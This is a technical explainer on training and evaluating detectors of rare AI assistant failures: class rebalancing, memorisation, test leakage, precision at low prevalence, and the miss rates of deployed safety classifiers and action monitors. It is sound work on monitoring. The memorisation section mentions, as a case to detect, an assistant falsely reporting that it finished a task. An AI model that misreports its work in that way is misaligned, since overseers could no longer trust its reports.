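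When only decisions matter, adjusting scores after training can work as well as the more elaborate training methods. In Mor and Carmon's model, a well-chosen shift after training is at least as good as the best margins when all classes are equally distinct. If the rarer classes are more distinct, margins usually do better. The best shift in their model can be proportional to class size, whereas Menon and colleagues use the logarithm of class size. This is another sign that scores from a network that has fitted all its training data do not behave like log-odds. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned a large image model, the proportional shift did slightly better than the logarithmic one in one of three tasks and worse in the other two.

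Adjusting afterwards is the better default when the developer needs probabilities, when the deployment prevalence may change, or when some failures do more harm than others. It takes no retraining, and if the prevalence changes, the developer only has to change the divisor. With two classes, however, it cannot change how the model ranks conversations.

Changing the training is worthwhile when it improves that ranking, which the developer can check by comparing AUCs on held-out data. It can also be worthwhile when a system outputs only a yes or no and nobody can move its threshold. If the developer chooses a model trained with margins, multipliers or a polynomial loss, its scores no longer correspond to any known prevalence, so dividing the odds by 999 would be wrong unless the scores are calibrated first. Calibrating them on held-out enriched data gives them known prior odds of 1 to 1, which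 makes the division valid.

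## Repeating rare examples and the memorization that follows

A developer can also give failures more influence by repeating them in the training data. Balancing the million conversations this way requires repeating each failure 999 times for every pass over the non-failures. After three passes, the network has been trained on each failure almost 3,000 times, and half of its training examples have come from the same 1,000 conversations.

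Repeating rare failures often trains a network faster than weighting them, but it also leads the network to memorise them. If the developer copies the failures before setting test data aside, the test will not detect this memorisation because it will include failures the network saw in training.

### Repeating and weighting differ in small batches

Copying a failure 999 times adds as much to the total loss as giving it a weight of 999. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods are equivalent when every training step uses the whole dataset, but not when each step uses a small random batch, which is how nearly all large networks are trained.

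Suppose each batch holds 100 conversations. If the developer draws them from the original million and weights the failures, about nine batches in ten contain no failures. The network trains only on non-failures for several steps, then on a batch in which a failure has 999 times the influence of each non-failure. With repetition, each batch contains about 50 failures, each with ordinary influence. The average step is the same under both methods, but individual steps vary far more under weighting.

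An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculate how much more. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares the developer wants the two classes to have, f₁ and f₂ their shares of the dataset, and g₁ and g₂ their *gradients* (the changes in parameters that would reduce their losses fastest). For one randomly drawn example, the average squared gradient is

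repeating: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²

weighting: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂².

The variance is the mean squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient, which is the same for repetition and weighting. In the running example, a₁ is 0.5 and f₁ is 0.001, so the failures contribute 0.5g₁² to the mean squared gradient with repetition and 250g₁² with weights. Larger batches reduce both variances but leave their ratio unchanged.

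Noisy steps also limit the *learning rate*, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. An and colleagues analyse a loss with two minima, the better of which depends on a class that makes up 60% of the population (a) but only 10% of the data (f). Their condition for weighted training to stay near that minimum simplifies to a learning rate of at most 2f/a, which is 0.33 here. With resampling, the limit is 2. At a rate of 0.5, the weighted run left the better minimum within a few steps and settled in the worse one, while the resampled run stayed. In the running example, the same formula gives a limit of 0.004 with weights, which is 1/500 of the limit with repetition.

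Weights cause much less trouble when they correct an enriched set to match deployment frequencies. In the set of 2,000 conversations, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998, so no example has more than about twice the average influence, and the largest stable learning rate only halves.

Li and colleagues compared repetition with weighting in a model that translated English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. The variance in gradient size between batches was 0.62 with repetition and 2.25 with weighting. Repetition improved the Romanian translations sooner, but given enough training both methods reached the same validation loss. When they paired Romanian with French and repeated the Romanian data heavily, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

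An and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. After five epochs, the AUC was 0.928 without balancing, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with repetition. Five epochs may have been too few for the weighted network to match the one trained with repetition.

### How many repeats a language model needs to memorise a text

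Memorisation is easiest to measure in language models, because researchers can check whether a model reproduces a text or assigns it an unusually high probability. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews this work, including studies led by Nicholas Carlini from 2019 onwards. The best-supported finding is that repeating a text makes it easier to extract from the model. Larger models memorise more text and do so after fewer repeats. Teams led by Katherine Lee and Nikhil Kandpal found in 2022 that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation and often improves the model.

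In ordinary web text, the most repeated passages may also be the simplest, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity leads a model to memorize them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly assigning texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). The inserted copies made up less than 0.1% of the data.

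The table gives results for the larger model and larger dataset. Each figure is an AUC, here the chance that a training text has a lower loss than a text not used in training. A value of 0.5 means the loss distinguishes the two no better than chance.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
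| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By 64 copies, almost no overlap remained between seen and unseen texts. The same number of copies had a stronger effect in the 100-billion-token dataset, where other text diluted them less. Balancing the running example takes 999 copies per pass, which make up half of the training data, far beyond anything in this experiment.

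Repetition can also damage what a model learns from the rest of its data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small repeated subset. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as badly as one with 340 million. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny one very many times did little harm. The damage peaked around the point where the model had almost perfectly learned the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising a subset of that size uses up much of the model's capacity.

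Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repeated data lose their value by comparing repeated training runs with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

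Further repeats can raise the loss. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rises after too many repeats, whereas earlier formulas had predicted that it would level off. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the same total amount of repetition on fewer samples raised the loss. Balancing by repetition concentrates it in this way, since all the repeats fall on one conversation in a thousand.

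### High sensitivity on old failures, low sensitivity on new ones

A small calculation shows why copies encourage memorisation. Suppose one failure contains a phrase that appears in no other conversation, and the rest of its text leaves the model at even odds. The model can fit this failure by giving the phrase a coefficient w. With k copies and an L2 penalty of w²/2, the best coefficient minimises

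k · ln(1 + e^−w) + w²/2.

With one copy, w is 0.40, and the phrase multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. With 999 copies, w is 5.24, and the phrase multiplies the odds by about 190. The evidence is a single conversation either way, but the copies overwhelm the penalty that would have kept the model cautious. (A weight of 999 has the same effect once training has converged.)

The phrase doesn't help the detector recognise new failures, and it raises the score of any harmless conversation that contains it. Suppose the developer trains the detector on 800 failures and tests it on another 200. If it flags all 800 of the training failures but only 120 of the others, its sensitivity to new failures is 60%. Pooling all 1,000 would give 92%, and testing only on the training failures would give 100%.

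The scores can be equally misleading, because a detector that has memorised its training failures may score new conversations as confidently as the ones it trained on, including the 80 failures it misses. Dividing the odds by 999 does not correct this overconfidence.

The Hubble models provide indirect evidence that memorised answers transfer poorly. Wei and colleagues added standard test questions and their answers to the models' training data. On three of the tests, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on a test called WinoGrande it fell. WinoGrande questions come in nearly identical pairs, and the models did worse on the unseen twin of a memorised question than on unrelated new questions. A failure detector could make a similar mistake if it memorised a conversation in which the assistant falsely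 reported finishing a task, then saw an almost identical one in which the report was true. The Hubble models were answering questions, though, so a detector trained directly on labels might behave differently.

Repetition did help the models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained on worked solutions, even as the loss on held-out solutions got worse. It helped partly because it taught the models to finish their answers. One model completed 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. This benefit wouldn't apply to a detector that outputs a single score, since it has no long answer to finish. Heavy repetition also hurt the smallest model they tested, whose average score fell from 29% after 8 epochs to 12% after 128.

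### Copies on both sides of the split

Held-out failures reveal memorization only if no copies of them are in the training data. If the developer makes 999 copies of each failure and then sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, every failure in the test set will have about 800 copies in the training set. The detector above would then appear to catch 100% of failures instead of 60%. Even one extra copy of each failure causes serious leakage, because when one copy is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

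The same leak disables some of the usual safeguards. Early stopping won't detect overfitting if the validation failures are copies of the training failures. Temperature scaling fitted on those copies won't moderate the extreme scores, because those scores are correct for the copies.

Vandewiele and colleagues, in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), examined attempts to predict premature birth from recordings of pregnant women. Mistakenly oversampling before splitting the data produced scores that mostly reflected the models' ability to memorise. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the data were split first.

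Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured the effect on records of 7,043 telephone customers, about a quarter of whom had cancelled their service. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the F1 score by an average of 13.1 percentage points across ten kinds of classifier and 15 random seeds. About 36% of the synthetic training points were interpolations of customers in the test set. Class weights calculated before the split did not inflate the score, because they add no rows to the data. Exact copies should leak at least as badly as SMOTE's interpolations, although Roy did not test them.

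Many publications don't give enough detail to rule out leakage. Of the 71 studies of balancing methods in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 34 reported resampling only the training data, 36 gave no indication either way, and one appears to have oversampled the whole dataset. An and colleagues do not state whether they split the data before oversampling in their bank experiment. If they oversampled first, leakage could account for some of repetition's advantage over weighting.

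Splitting first is necessary but may not be enough, because real failures can be near-copies of one another. One software bug might produce 50 almost identical failures, and a random split would put some on each side. The developer should keep all failures from the same incident, and any rewritten versions of them, on the same side. A search for long shared passages can find near-copies that are not linked in the logs. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 training documents this way before inserting their test texts.

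### Fewer repeats and milder ratios

The developer can choose proportions between the natural ones and full balance. A common method, *temperature sampling*, draws from each class in proportion to its size raised to the power 1/τ. (This temperature is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling.) The proportions are natural at τ = 1 and approach equality as τ grows. The developer can also cap the number of repeats directly.

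| Sampling rule | Appearances of each failure per pass | Failures as a share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions (τ = 1) | 1 | 0.1% |
| Cap of four | 4 | 0.4% |
| τ = 2 | 32 | 3% |
| τ = 5 | 251 | 20% |
| Full balance | 999 | 50% |

The prior-shift adjustment divides the model's odds by the value in the middle column, provided the model is calibrated on its training distribution. For a model trained with τ = 2, the divisor is 32, not 999.

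Li and colleagues compared several sampling schedules for a language model trained on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili. English had 2,733 billion tokens available and Swahili had 1 billion. These are the losses on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Schedule | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 2.67 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 throughout | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Nearly equal shares throughout | 3.02 | 3.01 |
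| Heavy repetition up to a cap, then removal | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Rarer languages added only near the end | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| τ = 5 for the first half, then natural proportions | 2.75 | 2.94 |

The last schedule, which Li and colleagues proposed, gave the best result for Swahili with little loss in English. They argue that early repetition speeds up learning and that returning to natural proportions limits overfitting. But a billion tokens of Swahili are far more varied than 1,000 failures, so this experiment is a weak test of repeating a tiny set hundreds of times. The schedule also leaves the model's effective prevalence between those of its two phases, so a developer would have to calibrate the final scores on held-out data before adjusting them.

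When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading them throughout. Inserting texts early therefore protects against memorisation, but a model that forgets the text of its failures might also forget what they had in common.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at the company DatologyAI mixed specialised text, such as music notation, into general training data and found that some small datasets worked better when added late. A set of 30 million tokens worked better when added only during the last tenth of training, with about seven repeats, than when included from the start. A set of 3 million tokens repeated about 67 times in the same period still overfitted. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, the 1,000 failures would total only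 a million tokens, fewer than either set.

The DatologyAI experiments also suggest that the tolerable number of repeats depends on how much other data surrounds them. With 300 million specialised tokens, fine-tuning on those tokens alone began to overfit after about five epochs. When the same tokens made up 5% of a larger mixture, a model could train on them 33 times and still overfit less during later fine-tuning than a model whose earlier training had not included them. At 10% of the mixture, overfitting began after roughly 20 repeats. Fully balancing rare and common examples raises the rare share to 50%, leaving much less other data to limit memorisation.

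Stronger regularisation can make repeats less harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained language models for up to 16 epochs and approximated the extra loss from repetition as

P × (number of extra epochs) × (parameters / unique tokens),

where P is a constant fitted to the training setup. Raising *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters at every step, to ten times its usual strength reduced P by about 70%. By this formula, a model could take about three times as many extra epochs for the same damage. A more flexible version of the formula fitted better and showed each extra epoch doing more harm than the last, so extrapolating to hundreds of repeats would be unsafe. Strong weight decay also has a cost of its own, and it beat the usual setting only above a certain compute budget.

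Paraphrasing each failure avoids exact copies, but the evidence that this helps is thin. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the invented biographies. Given only a person's name, the larger model recalled private details more accurately than a model trained on exact copies, at least when there were many paraphrases. This suggests it had learned the facts and not just the wording. But a model trained on paraphrased exam questions still could not answer the originals. Paraphrases of 1,000 failures also contain no new kinds of failure, and if they differ systematically from real ones, they break the assumption behind the prior-shift adjustment, as SMOTE's synthetic cases do.

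None of these studies establishes how many repeats are safe for a failure detector. A reasonable approach is to start with a few, increase the number gradually, and stop when sensitivity to held-out failures from separate incidents no longer improves at a fixed false positive rate. Pilot runs need the same number of repeats as the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that small pilots can mislead because they repeat scarce data less often. A pilot that balanced all 1,000 failures against 100,000 non-failures would show each failure only 100 times per pass, so it could show little overfitting even if the full run, with 999 repeats per pass, would overfit badly.

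## Precision and false alarms measured on enriched test sets

Even with a clean split between training and test failures, a developer has to work out how often a detector's flags will be right in real use. In the running example, precision is 98.9% on the enriched set but would be 8.3% in deployment. Reweighting the same test results recovers the lower figure, provided the set has enough non-failures and they resemble those in real traffic.

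### From error rates to false alarms

As shown earlier, Bayes' rule gives precision from the sensitivity s, the false positive rate f and the prevalence π:

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

Here sπ is the share of all conversations that are failures the detector catches, and f(1 − π) is the share that are false alarms. The number of false alarms per failure caught is therefore

f(1 − π) / (sπ).

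With s = 0.9, f = 0.01 and π = 0.001, this is 0.00999/0.0009, or about 11 false alarms for each failure caught. The same detector gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per failure caught | False positive rate at which half of all flags are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 | 90% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 0.91% |
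| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 | 0.090% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 | 0.0090% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 | 0.00090% |

For rare failures, the false positive rate in the last column is almost exactly sensitivity times prevalence. For nine in ten flags to be real, the rate must be one ninth of that, which is 0.01% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect about ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000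 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems far more than missed intrusions do.

He also argued that operators would start ignoring alarms well before precision fell that low. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he treated the 50% figure as an assumption.

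Low precision can be acceptable if checking a flag is quick. If a reviewer takes three minutes per conversation, reading all 10,890 flagged conversations takes about 545 hours, or 36 minutes per failure found. Reading random conversations instead would take about 50 hours per failure. The detector would be much harder to justify if it blocked conversations automatically, because it would interrupt 9,990 users who had done nothing wrong.

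### Which scores carry over to deployment

As explained earlier, selection by label preserves sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC, which is the area under the *ROC curve*. Measures that combine counts from both classes usually change:

| Measure | Enriched set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.15 |
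| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of a detector that flags nothing | 50% | 99.9% |

The deployment column comes from counting each non-failure in the enriched set 999 times, as before, and then applying the usual formulas.

Readers can convert a published precision to the precision in real use if they know the prevalence both there and in the enriched test set. In the enriched set, the odds that a flag is right are 900 to 10. Dividing them by 999, the factor by which enrichment raised the odds of a case, gives 900 to 9,990 in real use. Readers can convert a published F1 score too if they also know the sensitivity, because the two together determine the precision.

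The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold changes. Reweighting it means recalculating precision at every threshold, which requires the individual scores or the full curve, not just the area under it. The area that random scores give also changes, because it equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 in the enriched set and 0.001 in deployment.

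### ROC curves or precision-recall curves

Researchers disagree about whether to use ROC or precision-recall curves for rare events. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on the ROC curve, it found 500 positives in both cases, but produced 160 false positives in the first and 1,600 in the second. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25% while the ROC curve stayed the same. They argue that readers can easily mistake a good ROC curve for a sign of reliable predictions.

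They also give an example in which accuracy is 60% on both a balanced and an imbalanced dataset, but only because the classifier is right equally often on each class. In the running example, the classifier is right on 90% of failures and 99% of non-failures, so its accuracy depends on the proportion of failures in the dataset.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better way to compare models when one class is rare. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing to support it. Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages over the failures. For each failure, set the threshold at its score, and let F be the false positive rate and A the share of all conversations that score higher. Then

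ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/A.

Dividing by A gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where A is small. If a non-failure ranks just above a failure, swapping them raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are, but raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. So the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare failures are.

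Two hypothetical detectors show how much can depend on this. Detector A scores half the failures above every non-failure and the other half in the middle of the non-failures. Detector B scores all the failures just below the top 1% of non-failures.

| | ROC area | Precision-recall area, enriched set | Precision-recall area, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Detector B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

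If reviewers can read only the 500 highest-scoring conversations out of the million, A finds 500 failures and B finds none. If they can read 11,000, A still finds 500, but B finds all 1,000. Neither area shows this difference, so a developer who knows how many conversations reviewers can read should compare how many failures each detector finds in that number. The example also shows that precision-recall areas from an enriched set can rank detectors in the wrong order for deployment, even when the sample perfectly represents the cases within each label.

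McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are a serious problem or the eventual use is unknown, and the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and only the top-ranked cases will receive attention. They also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, it mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was weaker, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. In the running example, long tasks fail about 76 times as often as other conversations, so choosing a detector by precision-recall area could favour one that finds failures in long tasks but misses them in other conversations.

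### Too few non-failures to measure a low false positive rate

Reweighting cannot make up for having too few non-failures in the test set. Suppose the developer improves the detector until its false positive rate is 0.01%, so that 90% of its flags are real failures. Among 1,000 non-failures, the expected number of false alarms is 0.1, so the test will probably produce none, and the estimated precision would be 100%. A single false alarm would count as 999 after reweighting and lower the estimate to 47%. The test cannot produce an estimate between 47% and 100%, although the true precision is 90%.

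If a test finds no false alarms among 1,000 non-failures, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only 23% of flags would be real failures. Cisco, which sells security software, suggests as a rule of thumb using 16/p harmless examples to measure a false positive rate p to within 50% either way. Measuring a rate of 0.01% would therefore take 160,000 harmless examples.

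Small test sets are common when the harmful material is sensitive. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that detects attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. On synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so there may have been only about 80 harmless prompts. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with a false positive rate of almost 4%. On live traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East.

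Developers can often get much tighter limits from unlabelled traffic. If a detector flags 0.05% of random conversations, its false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong.

### Non-failures chosen to be difficult

A larger test set does not help if its non-failures are unlike those in deployment. Developers often include *hard negatives*, harmless cases that resemble failures, because they show where a detector raises false alarms.

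In the running example, 49,200 of the 999,000 non-failures are long tasks. Suppose the detector flags 15% of these and 0.27% of the others, so the overall false positive rate is still about 1%. A test set whose non-failures were all long tasks would give a false positive rate of 15%, and reweighting by class would then put the deployment precision at 0.6% instead of the correct 8.3%.

If the developer had instead drawn 500 successful long tasks and 500 other non-failures at random and recorded each example's group, weighting the two groups separately would fix the problem. Each long task would represent about 98 conversations, and each of the others about 1,900. Examples that someone picked because they looked tricky can't be weighted this way.

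Non-failures that are too easy cause the opposite error. Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help control other genes. One test set used shuffled versions of real microRNAs as negatives. The other used stretches of a worm's genome that an earlier program had picked out as plausible candidates. For a program called MiRFinder, the ROC area fell from 0.992 on the first set to 0.772 on the second, and the precision-recall area fell from 0.945 to 0.106. Positives were rarer in the second set, which explains part of the drop in precision-recall area but cannot explain the drop in ROC area. The ranking of the programs also changed, with RNAmicro moving from the lowest ROC area to the highest. The positives also differed between the sets, so the negatives may not account for the whole change.

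### Safety classifiers on test sets and live traffic

In the Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block requests for help with chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 live conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. On harmless chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 1.5% for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA figure is useful to a chemist wondering whether the system will refuse their questions, but it is almost 70 times the increase on live traffic.

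Ordinary conversations predicted live behaviour much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of three later systems using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with a target of flagging 0.1%. In a two-stage system, the target applied to the second stage alone. In production, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries, so WildChat overestimated the production rate by less than a factor of three. A fourth system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial in December 2025.

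These low rates do not determine precision, which also depends on how common real attacks are. If one query in 100,000 were an attack, at most one in 50 of the fourth system's flags would be correct.

Using two stages makes low false positive rates easier to reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and a slower second stage re-examined those and reduced the flagged share to 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the actions flagged by the first stage would be dangerous, making the second stage's task much easier.

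The full system missed 17% of real dangerous actions, but Anthropic had only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, about 17% of the system's blocks would be correct. Anthropic accepts false alarms because each one usually causes little disruption, since the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

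### Human reviewers change with prevalence

A fixed program's sensitivity doesn't depend on how common the target cases are, but a person's might. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

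Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped known cases into the normal work of a breast-screening practice, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed more cancers there than when some of them read the same cases in a laboratory set with many more cancers. An enriched test can therefore overstate how well people will do in routine work, and weighting the cases cannot correct this because the readers behaved differently in the two settings.

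Other radiology studies found a smaller effect, mostly at higher prevalences. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that varying the prevalence between 2% and 28% in a laboratory did not significantly change radiologists' accuracy. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* draws on two studies in which 22 radiologists examined sets of 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Readers who expected 9 abnormal images spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal one, while those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* notes that eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found longer viewing times but no difference in accuracy. None of these studies tested a prevalence as low as that in cancer screening.

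Part of the effect may be a change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target. Wolfe's team later tried seven ways to reduce misses, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in short bursts of common targets with feedback worked. This also increased false alarms, as requiring less evidence would. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

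People approving an AI agent's actions face a similar task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The study did not vary the prevalence of dangerous commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

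This affects how strict a detector should be when people check its flags. In the running example, 8.3% of flagged conversations are failures. If reviewers missed 16% of those failures, as Wolfe's volunteers did at 10% prevalence, the detector and reviewers together would catch 76% of all failures. A stricter detector with 85% sensitivity and 50% precision would flag fewer failures, but if reviewers then missed only 7% of those, the two together would catch 79%. Reading conversations is different from searching images, so the developer would need to measure the reviewers' miss rate directly by hiding a few known failures in their normal queue.

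## Estimating how common failures are from imperfect detectors

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how many failures there were, for example to tell whether a new version of the assistant fails more often than the last. Researchers call this *quantification*, which means estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data rather than labelling each item. A detector can be useful for this even if most of its flags are wrong, because the developer can subtract the expected number of false alarms. But when one conversation in 1,000 is a failure, the developer needs a far more precise estimate of the false positive rate than an enriched set of 2,000 conversations can provide.

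### Correcting the count of flags

The detector in the running example flags 10,890 of the million conversations, or 1.09%, but only 0.1% are failures. Counting flags therefore overstates the failure rate by a factor of about 11, and counting flags in more traffic would not reduce this error. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that looks for solar panels in satellite images. It correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of which have panels, it would flag 98 houses with panels and 27 without, for a count of 125. In a city ten times as large, it would count 1,250 instead of 1,000, the same 25% error.

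With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and prevalence π, the share of conversations that the detector flags is

p = sπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and machine-learning researchers call it the *adjusted count*. In the running example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. Both error rates can be measured on the enriched set because selecting cases by label doesn't change them.

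The raw count is correct at only one prevalence, f/(f + 1 − s), where false alarms and misses cancel out. For this detector, that prevalence is 9.1%. When failures are rarer than that, the raw count overstates how common they are.

### A small error in the false positive rate

The adjusted count subtracts 1.00% from 1.09%, so a slight error in either number can overwhelm the difference. The enriched set has 1,000 non-failures, and the detector should flag about 10 of them. A random draw could easily contain a few more or fewer:

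| Non-failures flagged, out of 1,000 | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.44% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 11 | 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 13 | 1.3% | −0.24% |

The standard error of the false positive rate f is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. An error in f moves the estimated failure rate by (1 − π)/(s − f) times as much, here 1.12 times, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.35 points, more than three times the true value. The estimate would be negative in about four draws out of ten. Developers usually report negative estimates as zero, which makes the average estimate too high because the overestimates remain.

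The other two inputs add far less error. Measuring sensitivity on 1,000 failures adds about 0.001 points, and random variation in the flags on a million conversations adds about 0.01. Reducing the error from the false positive rate to 0.01 points would take about 1.25 million labelled non-failures. A developer could get the same precision without the detector by labelling 100,000 random conversations and counting the failures.

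A detector with the same sensitivity but a false positive rate of 0.01% would need only about 12,000 labelled non-failures. When failures are rare, the error is roughly proportional to √f / (s − f), where f is the false positive rate and s is the sensitivity, so it can be worth giving up some sensitivity to get fewer false alarms. For example, a threshold with 50% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.01% would give about a fifth of the original detector's error. A developer who knows only the sensitivity can still set an upper limit on the failure rate by assuming there are no false alarms, which here gives 1.09%/0.9, or 1.2%.

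### Methods that use the whole score

The adjusted count reduces each score to a yes or no. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) describes many alternatives, most of which use more of the information in the scores. Like the adjusted count, most of them assume that only the shares of the two classes have changed in deployment traffic.

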